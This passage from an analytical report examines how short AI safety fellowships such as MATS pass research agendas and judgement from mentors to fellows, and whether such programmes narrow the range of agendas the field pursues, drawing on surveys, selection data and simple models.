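For the 9,296 people with exactly two supervisors, the researchers tested whether having dissimilar supervisors helped. They scored diversity by academic ancestry, with 0 if one supervisor trained the other, 0.5 if the same person trained both, and 1 if the two had no known academic ancestor in common. Going from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of never supervising anyone by 1.135, a result of borderline statistical significance, and the expected number of students by 1.074.

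Together, the two figures imply that having unrelated supervisors makes a trainee's outcome slightly riskier but barely changes the average number of students. If 60% of trainees with closely related supervisors never supervised anyone and the rest had five students on average, the overall average would be 2.0. With unrelated supervisors, 63% would never supervise anyone and the rest would have 5.4 students on average, so the overall average would still be about 2.0.

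Academic ancestry is a crude proxy for expertise, though. Three quarters of the pairs scored 0.8 or more, so the measure mostly separates close academic relatives, such as a professor and a former student in the same group, from everyone else. Supervisors with no common ancestor may still share a research agenda, and two students of the same professor may now work on very different problems.

The two studies' findings on failure differ. Dissimilar mentors were associated with a better chance of staying in academia in the life sciences and, perhaps, a worse chance in mathematics. This may be partly because of timing, though the fields and measures also differ. A postdoc has completed a project to the first mentor's standards before starting with the second. A student with two supervisors at once has to satisfy both with the same project, and may produce work that neither fully values.

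### Caution and boldness under a single mentor

None of these studies observed trainees choosing between a safe project and a risky one. A trainee with one mentor might choose the safe project for several reasons, some of which researchers have tested indirectly.

A short deadline is the most obvious reason for fellows to avoid risky projects. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of academics considered hypothetical grants with randomly assigned amounts and durations. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly. People may also not do what they say they would. If the result applies to fellows, who have no job security, adding a few months to a programme would not by itself make them bolder.

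A related pressure is the need for a paper, since people without a permanent job need something to show for their time. If that pressure discourages risk, researchers should take more risks once they have tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the novelty of professors' work rises after tenure while their share of highly cited papers falls. But there is no sharp break at tenure, so the change could be due to age or growing resources. Money may not be enough to overcome the reluctance to take risks. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists avoided large changes of topic even when substantial grants were available for making them.

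A third reason for fellows to be cautious is that one mentor usually writes their most important reference. A fellow who suspects the mentor will judge the project by its result has good reason to pick a project that is sure to produce one. The findings on referees in PhD admissions suggest that such letters may affect who gets in, but don't show that trainees choose safer projects because of them.

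A mentor can also make a trainee bolder by limiting the damage from a failed project. The mentor might explain in a reference that the idea was good and the work careful, add the trainee to a second project that is going well, or support an application for an extension. This seems plausible, but none of the studies above tests it. The nearest evidence, on autonomy and publications in Japan, suggests that trainees of creative mentors bear at least part of the damage themselves.

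Mentors may also encourage more risk than is good for the trainee. In the example at the start of this section, the mentor of 20 risky projects could expect two to succeed and might be satisfied with that, but the other 18 trainees would have nothing to show. A mentor who recommends a risky project should therefore tell the trainee roughly how likely it is to fail and what they will have if it does.

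### A second mentor in a three-month programme

A second mentor from another agenda could help a fellow by supplying ideas to combine with the first mentor's or by making the fellow less dependent on one person's opinion. Combining ideas is unlikely to work in three months. The trainees in Liénard and colleagues' study combined two kinds of expertise after years with each mentor. A fellow who took two weeks to learn the basics of a second agenda would use a sixth of a 12-week programme and then have to find a project that draws on both agendas.

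Joint supervision by people with different agendas might also raise the chance of ending with nothing, if the results from mathematics carry over to AI safety. Wuestman and colleagues advise having a back-up plan when supervisors are very different, in case progress is slow. Few fellows have time for both a main project and a back-up.

The second kind of help needs much less time. Someone outside the stream could spend an hour with the fellow when the project is chosen, another at the midpoint and a third on the draft. The two could agree at the start on what would count as a well-run failure, such as a clear negative result with usable code. The outsider could then write a credible reference even if the experiment didn't work, which would weaken one motive for playing safe. A referee who works on a different agenda might be even more valuable to fellows who want to move to that agenda afterwards.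 This arrangement is an extrapolation from weak evidence, but it would take about three hours of a second mentor's time and leave the decisions to the first mentor.

It might also help to choose a second mentor at a different career stage. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that PhD students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more, while students of mid- and late-career advisers were more likely to get academic jobs at top US institutions. The study suggests that universities pair junior and senior advisers to combine their strengths, but this is an inference from comparing students by their adviser's career stage, and the study did not test such pairs.

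Full supervision by a second mentor makes more sense in a fellowship's extension, especially if it follows the first mentor's project instead of running alongside it. The fellow would already have finished one piece of work and could more safely take on a less certain project. This is also closer to the sequence of mentors that Liénard and colleagues studied, though still much shorter.

A single fellowship could not easily find out whether second mentors change how often projects fail. If 30% of fellows normally ended without a usable result and a second mentor raised this to 35%, a randomised trial would need nearly 1,400 fellows in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while a cohort of 120 would provide 60 in each. Programmes could more easily study which projects fellows choose. They could randomly offer some fellows a second mentor and ask independent researchers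 to estimate, before the work begins, how likely each project is to fail and how much its success would matter.

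## What a fellowship of a few months can pass on

By the time a fellow and a mentor discuss how much risk to take, other people have decided which agendas the programme will offer. Those decisions bring like-minded people together before any teaching starts, which explains some of what looks like a mentor's influence.

### How an agenda reaches a fellow

MATS calls its process a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, the advisers rate people who want to be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. MATS published a detailed account of the process for its winter 2024–25 cohort. The 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, while the programme planned to take 80.

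MATS staff listed about 100 candidate advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers worked at AI safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmaking organisations, and most focused on applicants in their own fields. Each adviser rated applicants from 1 to 10. Staff generally accepted applicants with an average of at least 7. They also took some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to counter biases that the advisers might share. They accepted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. MATS accepted 38 mentors and 77 fellows in total.

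These thresholds are less exact than they look, because at least half the applicants were rated by four advisers or fewer. If different advisers' ratings of the same person have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four ratings has a standard error of 1 point. An applicant who would average 6.5 if every suitable expert rated them would then have a 31% chance of reaching 7. Disagreement this large is plausible given how little the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed, though MATS's advisers may agree more about people whose work they know.

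MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisers, after a reader objected that outsiders could not use anonymous statistics to check the chain. The 10 include Neel Nanda, a mentor, and Marius Hobbhahn, who had been a fellow two years earlier. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves. Even so, a mentor who advises can affect which other mentors join, and a former fellow who advises may apply standards learned from a mentor.

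Funders can influence this process at several points. MATS depends on donations, and some of its advisers worked for grantmakers. In 2024, MATS also considered whether fellows had secured outside funding when it decided who could stay for the extension. That funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also donated to MATS that year. A fellow whose project appealed to neither funder would probably have found it harder to continue.

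Before 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection*, MATS introduced a central review with three stages. An AI model first screened out people who clearly fell short. It then scored the rest, and about 600 applicants in the empirical track advanced based on their scores. In the third stage, applicants applied to particular streams, which ranked them. Mentors still choose whom they want, but now from a shortlist based on a common scoring system.

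That system favours people whose experience is already close to the streams' work. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives research skills half the weight in the empirical track's score. Applicants from an adjacent background keep 85% of their research-skills mark, and those from a distant one keep 60%. Someone from a distant background who earned full marks on everything would therefore score 80% of the maximum.

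Applicants also sort themselves by agenda. Of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first and another 26 joined their second or third choice, so 61% got one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list.

The chain at Anthropic is shorter and starts from the company's own research priorities. When Anthropic advertised in 2025 for someone to run its fellowship, the job included collecting project proposals from the company's researchers, asking for feedback on them, coordinating the selection of the best and matching fellows to projects. Fellows choose among the ideas that mentors pitch, so they can turn down any proposal but have little chance to pursue an agenda that nobody at the company has put forward.

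### Selection and teaching

Two kinds of decisions determine what a fellow works on. Some select people or projects that already fit an agenda, and others give a mentor the chance to change how the fellow thinks.

| Decision | Who makes it | Selection or teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Which mentors take part | Advisers and programme staff | Selection |
| Which streams to apply to | Applicants | Selection |
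| Which applicants to admit | Mentors | Selection |
| Which project to do | Mentor and fellow | Both |
| Which experiments to run and how to interpret them | Mentor and fellow | Teaching |
| Who stays for the extension | Programme staff, partly on the mentor's endorsement | Selection |
| Who gets a job afterwards | Employers, often on the mentor's reference | Selection |

Choosing a project may or may not teach a fellow research taste. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2023 fellows said they had total control over their research direction, another quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. Fellows who pick from a list may learn nothing about why the mentor listed that project. They would learn about research taste if they proposed five ideas and heard why the mentor would drop four of them, even if they ended up on the same project.

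### What fellows report gaining

Of the summer 2023 fellows, 61% said that at least half the value of MATS had come from their mentor. Mentors can also help in ways other than teaching. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls on the MATS website that his mentor discussed the research at length and advised on its direction, but also got the team access to models and a computing budget and introduced them to future collaborators.

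Later surveys have the same problem. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Alumni found mentors less valuable when the mentors had very little time or were new to mentoring. One alumnus said the main benefit was rapidly absorbing the world-models of experienced people, mostly mentors. Another thought the benefit came by osmosis and was hard to attribute to anyone in particular.

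The most recent figures come from a survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni chose to answer. An unsigned analysis of MATS data from May 2026 covers 106 of them and counts how they thought the programme had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
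| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the analysis, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skill ranks first in its own counts. Résumés, connections and references do add up to 75 mentions, but the table contains more answers than there were respondents, so some people must have given more than one. Apart from the bias of an optional survey, the main limitation is that the survey treats research and technical skill as one item, so an alumnus who learned to run experiments faster would have given the same answer as one who learned to pick better problems.

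The summer 2023 fellows rated how much MATS had improved two abilities closer to research taste, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10. The average was about 7 for working out their next research steps independently and 5.9 for explaining how their research would make AI safer. This is consistent with tactical taste improving faster than strategic taste, but the questions used different wording, and people are poor judges of how much their own judgement has improved.

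It is hard to separate taste from other strengths in mentors' ratings. *MATS fellow selection* analysed four cohorts in which mentors scored fellows on several qualities. A single overall factor accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation, and all the scores rose and fell with it. A mentor impressed by a fellow's code may also rate their judgement higher.

There is better evidence that fellows become familiar with an agenda. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows about the obstacles to a successful career in the field. Lack of experience with a specific agenda was among the obstacles that had shrunk most, along with lack of mentorship, collaborators and practice at writing grant proposals. More than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end.

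### What employers want from fellows

Whether former fellows keep to an agenda also depends on which jobs they can get. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. In an advertisement for an earlier round, it said that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer. Fellows from this and similar programmes also made up a majority of new hires to the company's Alignment Science team in the months before the 2025 job advertisement. The fellowship is therefore an important route into the company, but these numbers don't measure its influence on fellows. The advertisement for the earlier round also lists an interest in a full-time role at Anthropic among the qualities of a good applicant, so many fellows probably wanted to work there from the start.

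In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS found that technical organisations most wanted what it calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas. Most of these organisations also expected what MATS calls Connectors, people who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. MATS suggests that training people to set agendas may do more for the field than training more people to follow existing ones.

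Learning to execute a mentor's agenda is the surest way for fellows to get a job now, but that skill may lose value soonest. Fellows who try to set their own agenda within three months may have little to show an employer when the programme ends. The predictions about demand could be wrong, though. The report summarises impressions from interviews, and when a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, its author, John Teichman, replied that nobody had formally checked.

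Employers also told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. They instead gave most weight to having worked with the candidate or knowing someone who had. For a fellow, that person is usually the mentor. Some organisations wanted programmes to ask mentors for a standard evaluation with separate marks for research taste, speed, communication and independence. But mentors' existing scores are closely correlated, so such a form might give employers little more than one overall mark.

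Other interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Such trials might help employers choose whom to hire, but a mentor could hardly pass on much judgement in a month.

### Fellows who stayed and fellows who left

People who train with the same mentor can turn out differently, as shown by four former fellows of Evan Hubinger, a researcher now at Anthropic, who appear on the MATS website. Jesse Hoogland spent two successive phases of MATS in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and became interested during that time in how AI systems develop during training. Hoogland then helped organise two conferences that led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability, and now directs Timaeus, a research organisation that works on it.

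Marius Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability as a MATS fellow, later advised the program, and now heads Apollo Research. He says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS, but he mainly credits the other fellows. The founders were able to see one another's research and get to know each other before committing to anything.

The other two followed their mentor more closely. Johannes Treutlein joined Hubinger's existing projects and co-wrote a paper on which Hubinger was a lead author. Treutlein then started a PhD elsewhere and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Nina Panickssery published a prize-winning paper on steering language models, joined Anthropic and has since mentored fellows at MATS and SPAR. Fellows of other mentors have also stayed close, such as Cody Rushing, who continued to work on AI control with Buck Shlegeris and Redwood Research.

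These cases show only that a mentor's agenda doesn't always determine what a fellow goes on to do. They can't show how common either path is, because MATS chose them for a page that recruits applicants. They include nobody who left research or who tried and failed to start an agenda. Hoogland and Treutlein may already have wanted different things before they met Hubinger.

A mentor may even influence a fellow's decision to move away from the mentor's agenda. Hoogland could have learned from Hubinger how to recognise an important question and then used that skill to choose a different one, as Ma and colleagues suggest trainees of future prizewinners do. But the new agenda could equally have come from other fellows, from reading or from ideas Hoogland already had.

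### Which findings from longer training carry over

A fellow sees one project begin and may leave before it ends, whereas a PhD student usually sees several projects through from the first idea to the response from other researchers. Fellows in MATS's 2024 extension said they had only just built up momentum during the 10-week main phase and were far from having publishable results.

A fellowship of a few months is likely to pass on an agenda more fully than the judgement that produced it. Within weeks, a mentor can explain why a problem matters, which methods look promising and who else is working on it, and the fellow can use this immediately. Learning to choose problems requires seeing far more results than one project produces.

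Waldinger's finding that students suffered when their departments lost good professors probably carries over best to a short fellowship, because it concerns the whole research environment, and people can benefit from new colleagues, seminars and contacts within weeks. The 2024 alumni survey supports this, since more people gave high marks to their peers than to their mentors. The effect won't be the same size, because Waldinger's students spent years in their departments.

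Liu and colleagues' evidence that postdocs pick up their advisers' attitude to patenting is harder to apply to a fellowship of a few months. Postdocs work in the adviser's laboratory for years and can see how the adviser treats each new discovery. Fellows who meet their mentor for an hour a week mostly hear the mentor's stated opinions. They might still adopt habits that come up in every meeting, such as demanding a simple baseline before believing a result. But they would have few chances to see how the mentor handles rarer events, such as a rival's paper that undermines the agenda.

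Wang and Shibayama found that creative mentors made a difference only when students had a large part in the research decisions, and that the benefit appeared only years later. Fellows at MATS come closest to having that role during the extension, when they are expected to be more independent and usually see less of their mentor. Sara Price, who took part in 2024, called the extension the most valuable part of the programme because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. But independence helps a fellow learn a mentor's judgement only if the mentor still comments on the decisions. Alumni advised future fellows to prepare for mentors who engage much less often in the extension, and some fellows felt more isolated.

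The findings about mentors' career stage may not apply to fellowships at all. Malmgren and colleagues found that prolific mentors' early trainees did best, whereas MATS alumni said they got less from mentors with little experience. One possible explanation is that a new supervisor has years to improve during a student's PhD but only weeks during a fellowship. Malmgren and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the number of people the trainees later supervised, while MATS asked alumni for their opinion.

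Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 20% had a PhD, 40% had at most a master's degree and 40% had at most a bachelor's. Studies of postdocs fit the fellows with PhDs better than studies of PhD students do, because these fellows have already learned one supervisor's standards and can compare a new mentor's with them. No study of fellows has tested this, but each hour of mentoring may have more influence on those straight from a bachelor's degree, for better or worse, because they have less to compare it with.

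Other fellows do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among MATS fellows, 15% had done another fellowship before MATS and 7% afterwards. The true shares may be higher, because the data come from LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list less competitive programmes.

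Repeated fellowships resemble the sequence of dissimilar mentors that Liénard and colleagues studied. A fellow who spends three months on interpretability and three on AI governance might therefore benefit too, but would have far less knowledge of either field to combine. The benefit would be smaller if the two mentors shared the same assumptions. Some people may do a second fellowship because the first did not lead to a job, which would make repeat fellowships look less useful than they are.

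Clay also estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but calls this figure rough and does not say how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

### A study of applicants near the cut-off

Researchers could separate influence from selection by comparing fellows who narrowly got into a stream with applicants who narrowly missed it. Both groups wanted to work on the stream's agenda, and the mentor rated them almost equally. If their later careers differ, the fellowship is the most likely reason. None of the main fellowships has published such a comparison.

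For example, suppose that two years later 55% of applicants just above the cut-off are working on the stream's agenda, compared with 40% of those just below it. Then 40% of the fellows just above the cut-off would probably have chosen the agenda anyway, and the fellowship accounts for the other 15 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the fellows might credit the mentor with all 55%.

The method works best if the order of applicants near the cut-off is partly a matter of luck, and at MATS it probably is. According to *MATS fellow selection*, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the cohort. These figures may understate how well applications predict performance, because mentors evaluated only the applicants who were admitted. But they suggest that the last person admitted and the first person on the waiting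 list are often hard to tell apart.

The main difficulty is the number of people. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. The smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p) × (1/120 + 1/63)),

where p is the share of people with the outcome. With p at 0.5, the square root is 0.078 and the result is 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The 15-point effect in the example would usually go undetected.

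Even 22 points is optimistic, because the calculation uses everyone with an offer or a place on the waiting list, including people far from the cut-off. If only 40 people on each side were close enough to compare, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 31 points. Offers also don't fully determine who does a fellowship. About 90% of those with an offer accepted it, and if 20% of those on the waiting list found a similar fellowship elsewhere, the two groups would differ by only 70 percentage points in whether they did one. The fellowship would then have to change the outcome by 31 points to produce a 22-point gap between the full groups.

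Combining cohorts would solve this. Five cohorts the size of summer 2026 would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points if everyone were included, or ten if the comparison used only 40 people on each side of the cut-off from each cohort. At three cohorts a year, MATS would need about two years for the first option and a little over three for the second, plus time to follow people afterwards. Programmes could get there sooner by pooling their data.

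The study would also have to trace everyone, including people who left the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) similarly compared junior scientists whose applications for a major NIH grant had scored just above or just below the funding line. Among those who persevered, the ones who had narrowly missed the grant later did better than the ones who had narrowly won it. The paper had to check whether this was only because weaker scientists had dropped out after a rejection, and it argues that it was not. A fellowship study that counted only people still working in AI safety would face the same problem, because the weaker applicants on its waiting list may have left the field.

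A comparison at the cut-off measures the effect of the whole fellowship, including its peers, its stipend and the line on a résumé. To isolate the mentor's effect, researchers could study people who narrowly missed one stream and joined another. In summer 2026, 50 fellows joined a stream they had ranked second or lower, though some of them will have been far from an offer from their first choice and would have to be left out. If many of the rest later worked on the agenda of the stream they joined rather than that of their first choice, selection by interest could hardly explain it. The effect might be large enough to detect in a few cohorts, because mentors have much say over a fellow's first project.

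Researchers could also test whether fellows learn taste or only an agenda. A year after the decision, they could ask everyone on both sides of the cut-off to rank the same set of research ideas, whose results are known but not yet public. As in the earlier example of the ten ideas, they would compare each person's ranking with the results and with the mentor's ranking, to see whether the fellows had become more accurate or only agreed more with their mentor. These scores would give more information than a yes-or-no measure of someone's career. With 120 people in one group and 63 in the other, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

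The answer would apply to applicants near the cut-off. The strongest fellows might gain less because they could have found good colleagues without the programme, or they might gain more because mentors may give them extra time. But applicants near the cut-off are the relevant group for a programme deciding whether to admit ten more people.

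## Whether fellowships narrow the range of agendas

Fellowships admit new fellows every few months and decide which agendas they can work on. Some researchers worry that most of the field will end up working on the same few ideas.

### Homogenization, growth and justified agreement

Agenda homogenization is a fall in the variety of agendas that a field pursues. A rise in one agenda's share of researchers doesn't show on its own that this is happening. In a field with five agendas and 20 researchers on each, 40 newcomers joining the same agenda would raise its share from 20% to 43%, but the other four would still have 20 researchers each and could continue as before. If the 40 came from the other four agendas instead, 10 from each, those agendas would lose half their researchers and some might collapse.

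Researchers may also converge for a good reason. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, notes that almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory of burning in the 1770s, but the theory was dead by 1804. Chemistry lost variety but gained a better theory. A similar loss of variety in AI safety would be harmless if researchers left an agenda because its experiments had failed, but harmful if they left because no mentor offered it while the evidence was still inconclusive. Counting the researchers on each agenda would not distinguish these cases.

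People can also agree on the best agenda without all working on it. Ten researchers might all think interpretability has the best prospects, but three might work on something else in case it fails. Measuring homogenization therefore requires data on what people work on, and opinion surveys are a poor substitute.

### The effective number of agendas

Simply counting agendas can mislead. A field in which one agenda has 96% of the researchers and four others have 1% each is much less varied than a field with five equal agendas. The effective number of agendas allows for this. It is

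1 / Σp²,

where p is each agenda's share of the researchers and Σ means the sum over all agendas. With five equal agendas, each p² is 0.04, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. In the lopsided field, the effective number is about 1.1. The sum also has a simple meaning: it is the chance that two researchers picked at random work on the same agenda.

For winter 2024–25, MATS sorted its mentors and fellows into five tracks. The evaluations track covered tests of what models can and will do, and the AI agency track covered theories of how artificial agents behave and cooperate.

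| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| **Effective number** | **4.8** | **4.7** | **4.4** |

The choice of mentors hardly narrowed the range of agendas. Small groups are uneven by chance, and a random draw of 38 of these applicants would have had an effective number of about 4.5 on average, slightly less than the 4.7 of the mentors MATS accepted. The further fall to 4.4 happened because some tracks had more fellows per mentor. Interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, while governance mentors averaged 1.3.

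Tracks this broad can hide narrowing within them. Suppose five equal tracks each contain four equal agendas, giving an effective number of 20 agendas. If one agenda in each track grows to 70% of the track and the other three shrink to 10% each, the effective number of agendas falls to 9.6, while the effective number of tracks stays at 5. A single track can include very different work. In the biosecurity track that MATS introduced in autumn 2026, one stream studied protective equipment against engineered pathogens, and another built mathematical models to compare the cost-effectiveness of ways to limit pandemics.

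The result also depends on the choice of categories. MATS has since merged most of its experimental work into one "empirical" track. Counting the 59 fellows in oversight, interpretability and evaluations in winter 2024–25 as one track would lower that cohort's effective number from 4.4 to 1.6. Comparisons over time are therefore meaningful only if the categories stay the same.

Some newer figures exist, but none repeat the five-track count. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams of summer 2026 by subject, with 13 in control and oversight, 11 in tests for dangerous capabilities, eight in interpretability, two in security and one that fits nowhere else. One stream counts twice. The three largest groups make up 41%, 34% and 25% of their combined total. In winter 2024–25, the three matching tracks had 42%, 31% and 27% of their combined mentors. The effective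 number for these three subjects is 2.9 in both cohorts. This suggests little change, but the newer count covers streams rather than mentors and leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which selects its fellows separately.

The balance between empirical and other work may have shifted more. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 76% of applicants for summer 2026 expressed interest in the empirical track, compared with 85% of those who got an offer. For the policy and strategy track, the figures were 20% and 13%. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these percentages overlap and can't be used in the formula.

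As the programme has grown, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen from about 2.0 in winter 2024–25 to 1.7 the following summer, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and to 1.2 a year later, according to its *Summer 2026*. A cohort of a given size can therefore cover more agendas, as long as the additional mentors don't all work on the same ones.

### A simple model of copying

A field can lose agendas even if nobody prefers one to another, because newcomers copy existing agendas. A simple model illustrates how fast this could happen, though no programme recruits this way. In the model, a fellowship has 40 mentor slots, and each slot in a new cohort takes the agenda of a randomly chosen slot from the last cohort.

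One measure of diversity in this model is the chance that two slots have different agendas. Two new slots have a one in 40 chance of copying the same old slot, in which case they share its agenda. Otherwise they copy different old slots and are as likely to differ as those were. The chance that two slots differ therefore falls by a fortieth with each cohort and halves after about 27 cohorts, because (39/40)²⁷ is about 0.5. At three cohorts a year, that would take nine years, or 23 years with 100 slots instead of 40.

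Preference for one agenda narrows the range faster than random copying does. Suppose two agendas start with 20 slots each, and one grows 20% faster per cohort because applicants or funders like it better. The ratio between them is 1.2ᵗ after t cohorts. The favoured agenda has 90% of the slots when the ratio reaches 9, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.2, or about 12 cohorts. The chance that two randomly chosen slots have different agendas halves after about 10 cohorts, compared with 27 under random copying.

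People in the programme might not notice this at first. In the first new cohort, the favoured agenda would have about 22 of the 40 slots and the other 18, but chance alone often shifts the split by three slots in either direction.

Copying is probably slower in practice than in the model. A fellow usually needs years to become a mentor, so one round of copying takes much longer than one cohort. Most mentors also developed their agendas elsewhere. Preferences can take effect immediately, because they influence which established researchers become mentors and which streams applicants choose. This suggests that programmes worried about homogenization should pay more attention to what funders, applicants and employers favour than to whether fellows imitate their mentors.

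One exception is when a few decisions determine many slots. If large groups of mentors agreed on their projects, so that the 40 slots followed only 12 independent choices, random copying would halve diversity in eight cohorts. A pooled stream such as the one in summer 2026 could have this effect, although its mentors still pitch different projects.

### The growth of interpretability

Interpretability is the clearest case of an agenda that grew quickly within a fellowship. About a fifth of the projects in MATS's summer 2023 cohort were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network step by step. MATS reported that in the next cohort, in winter 2023–24, 37% of fellows' talks were on mechanistic interpretability and 52% featured interpretability of some kind. The first count covers projects and the second covers talks, so the rise is approximate.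 A few mentors can cause a change of this size. Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 fellows that winter.

MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the cohort and decided to support more work on evaluations, oversight, control and governance. It wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that could still be useful if some agendas failed. It was also concerned about its effect on the whole field, because each cohort had about 60 fellows when there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

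A rough calculation shows this concern was reasonable. If 20% of those 500 researchers worked on interpretability, five more cohorts like that one would raise the share to 32%, assuming every fellow stayed in the field and on the same subject. In practice, some fellows leave or change subject, so the effect would be smaller.

The rebalancing seems to have worked. A year later, 23% of fellows were in the interpretability track. MATS had accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, compared with 50% of the other applicants, though the advisers who rated them may also have preferred other candidates. Programme staff can evidently reverse a trend within two cohorts, much faster than either process in the copying model, and they could create one just as quickly.

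Some readers thought that MATS still neglected AI governance. One argued that MATS could not use fellows' interests to justify its mix of subjects, because it had shaped those interests when it chose its mentors and fellows. Staff replied that too few governance researchers were willing to mentor. They had approached seven for summer 2023, and one was interested. They then approached 25 for later cohorts and received seven expressions of interest. They added that other fellowships were already making good use of the available governance mentors.

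A field can be varied even if each programme is narrow. If two fellowships each cover a single, different agenda, the effective number of agendas is 1 for each fellowship and 2 for both together. The shortage of mentors seems to have eased soon afterwards. Fifteen governance and strategy researchers applied to mentor in winter 2024–25, and MATS accepted six.

### Insularity and the influence of funders

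A broader criticism concerns the community around the fellowships. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers and funders who live and work close together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, may mistake groupthink for truth and converge on a few ideas. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, funds MATS and many similar programmes. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

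The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for supervisors drew in other academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Other language-processing researchers complained that newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and keep reinventing existing methods.

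These are informed opinions, but they don't show that funders caused the growth. Many newcomers may find interpretability fascinating. It was the most common subject among mentor applicants in winter 2024–25, after MATS had announced that it wanted less interpretability work. MATS also cut back on interpretability while it depended on many of the same donors, which would be surprising if they were insisting on the subject. Interest in an agenda can fall even inside a close community, as when Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

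There is better evidence that funders have some influence on the mix of agendas. MATS said that the number of fellows it could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. A programme in this position has a reason to choose mentors its donors already like, even if no donor asks it to.

Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. But people recruited through personal contacts have probably read the same things and heard the same arguments, so recruiting this way could narrow the range of agendas without anyone intending it.

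### The case for spreading researchers out

Diversity of agendas is worth pursuing only if it makes the field more likely to succeed. Kitcher argues that it can, even when everyone agrees on which approach is best. In his example, chemists can choose between two methods for discovering the structure of an important molecule. They all know that the first is more promising, so they all use it. If it doesn't work for this molecule, the whole community fails.

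Kitcher gives the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly additional researchers help. Each new researcher adds less than the one before. If N researchers are available and at most one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 40 researchers, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the formula assigns about 23 researchers to the first method and 17 to the second. The community then has a 70% chance of success, compared with 49% if all 40 use the first method, because the last 17 would add very little to a method that already has 23.

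Self-interest can bring researchers close to this split. If they care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a method becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. People switch until nobody can gain by moving. In this example, that happens with 27 researchers on the first method and 13 on the second, which gives a 68% chance of success.

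In Kitcher's mechanism, researchers spread across agendas because crowding reduces each person's reward. AI safety fellows may have the opposite incentive. Many of the jobs open to them are for people who can work on established agendas, so a popular agenda can be more rewarding for a newcomer than a neglected one.

However, mentors' influence over which agendas their fellows choose could sometimes increase the variety of agendas. Kitcher notes that if a method needs many people before it becomes useful, a single person who switches to it achieves nothing. The head of a laboratory who brings students along can make the switch worthwhile. A mentor with several fellows could do the same for a neglected agenda.

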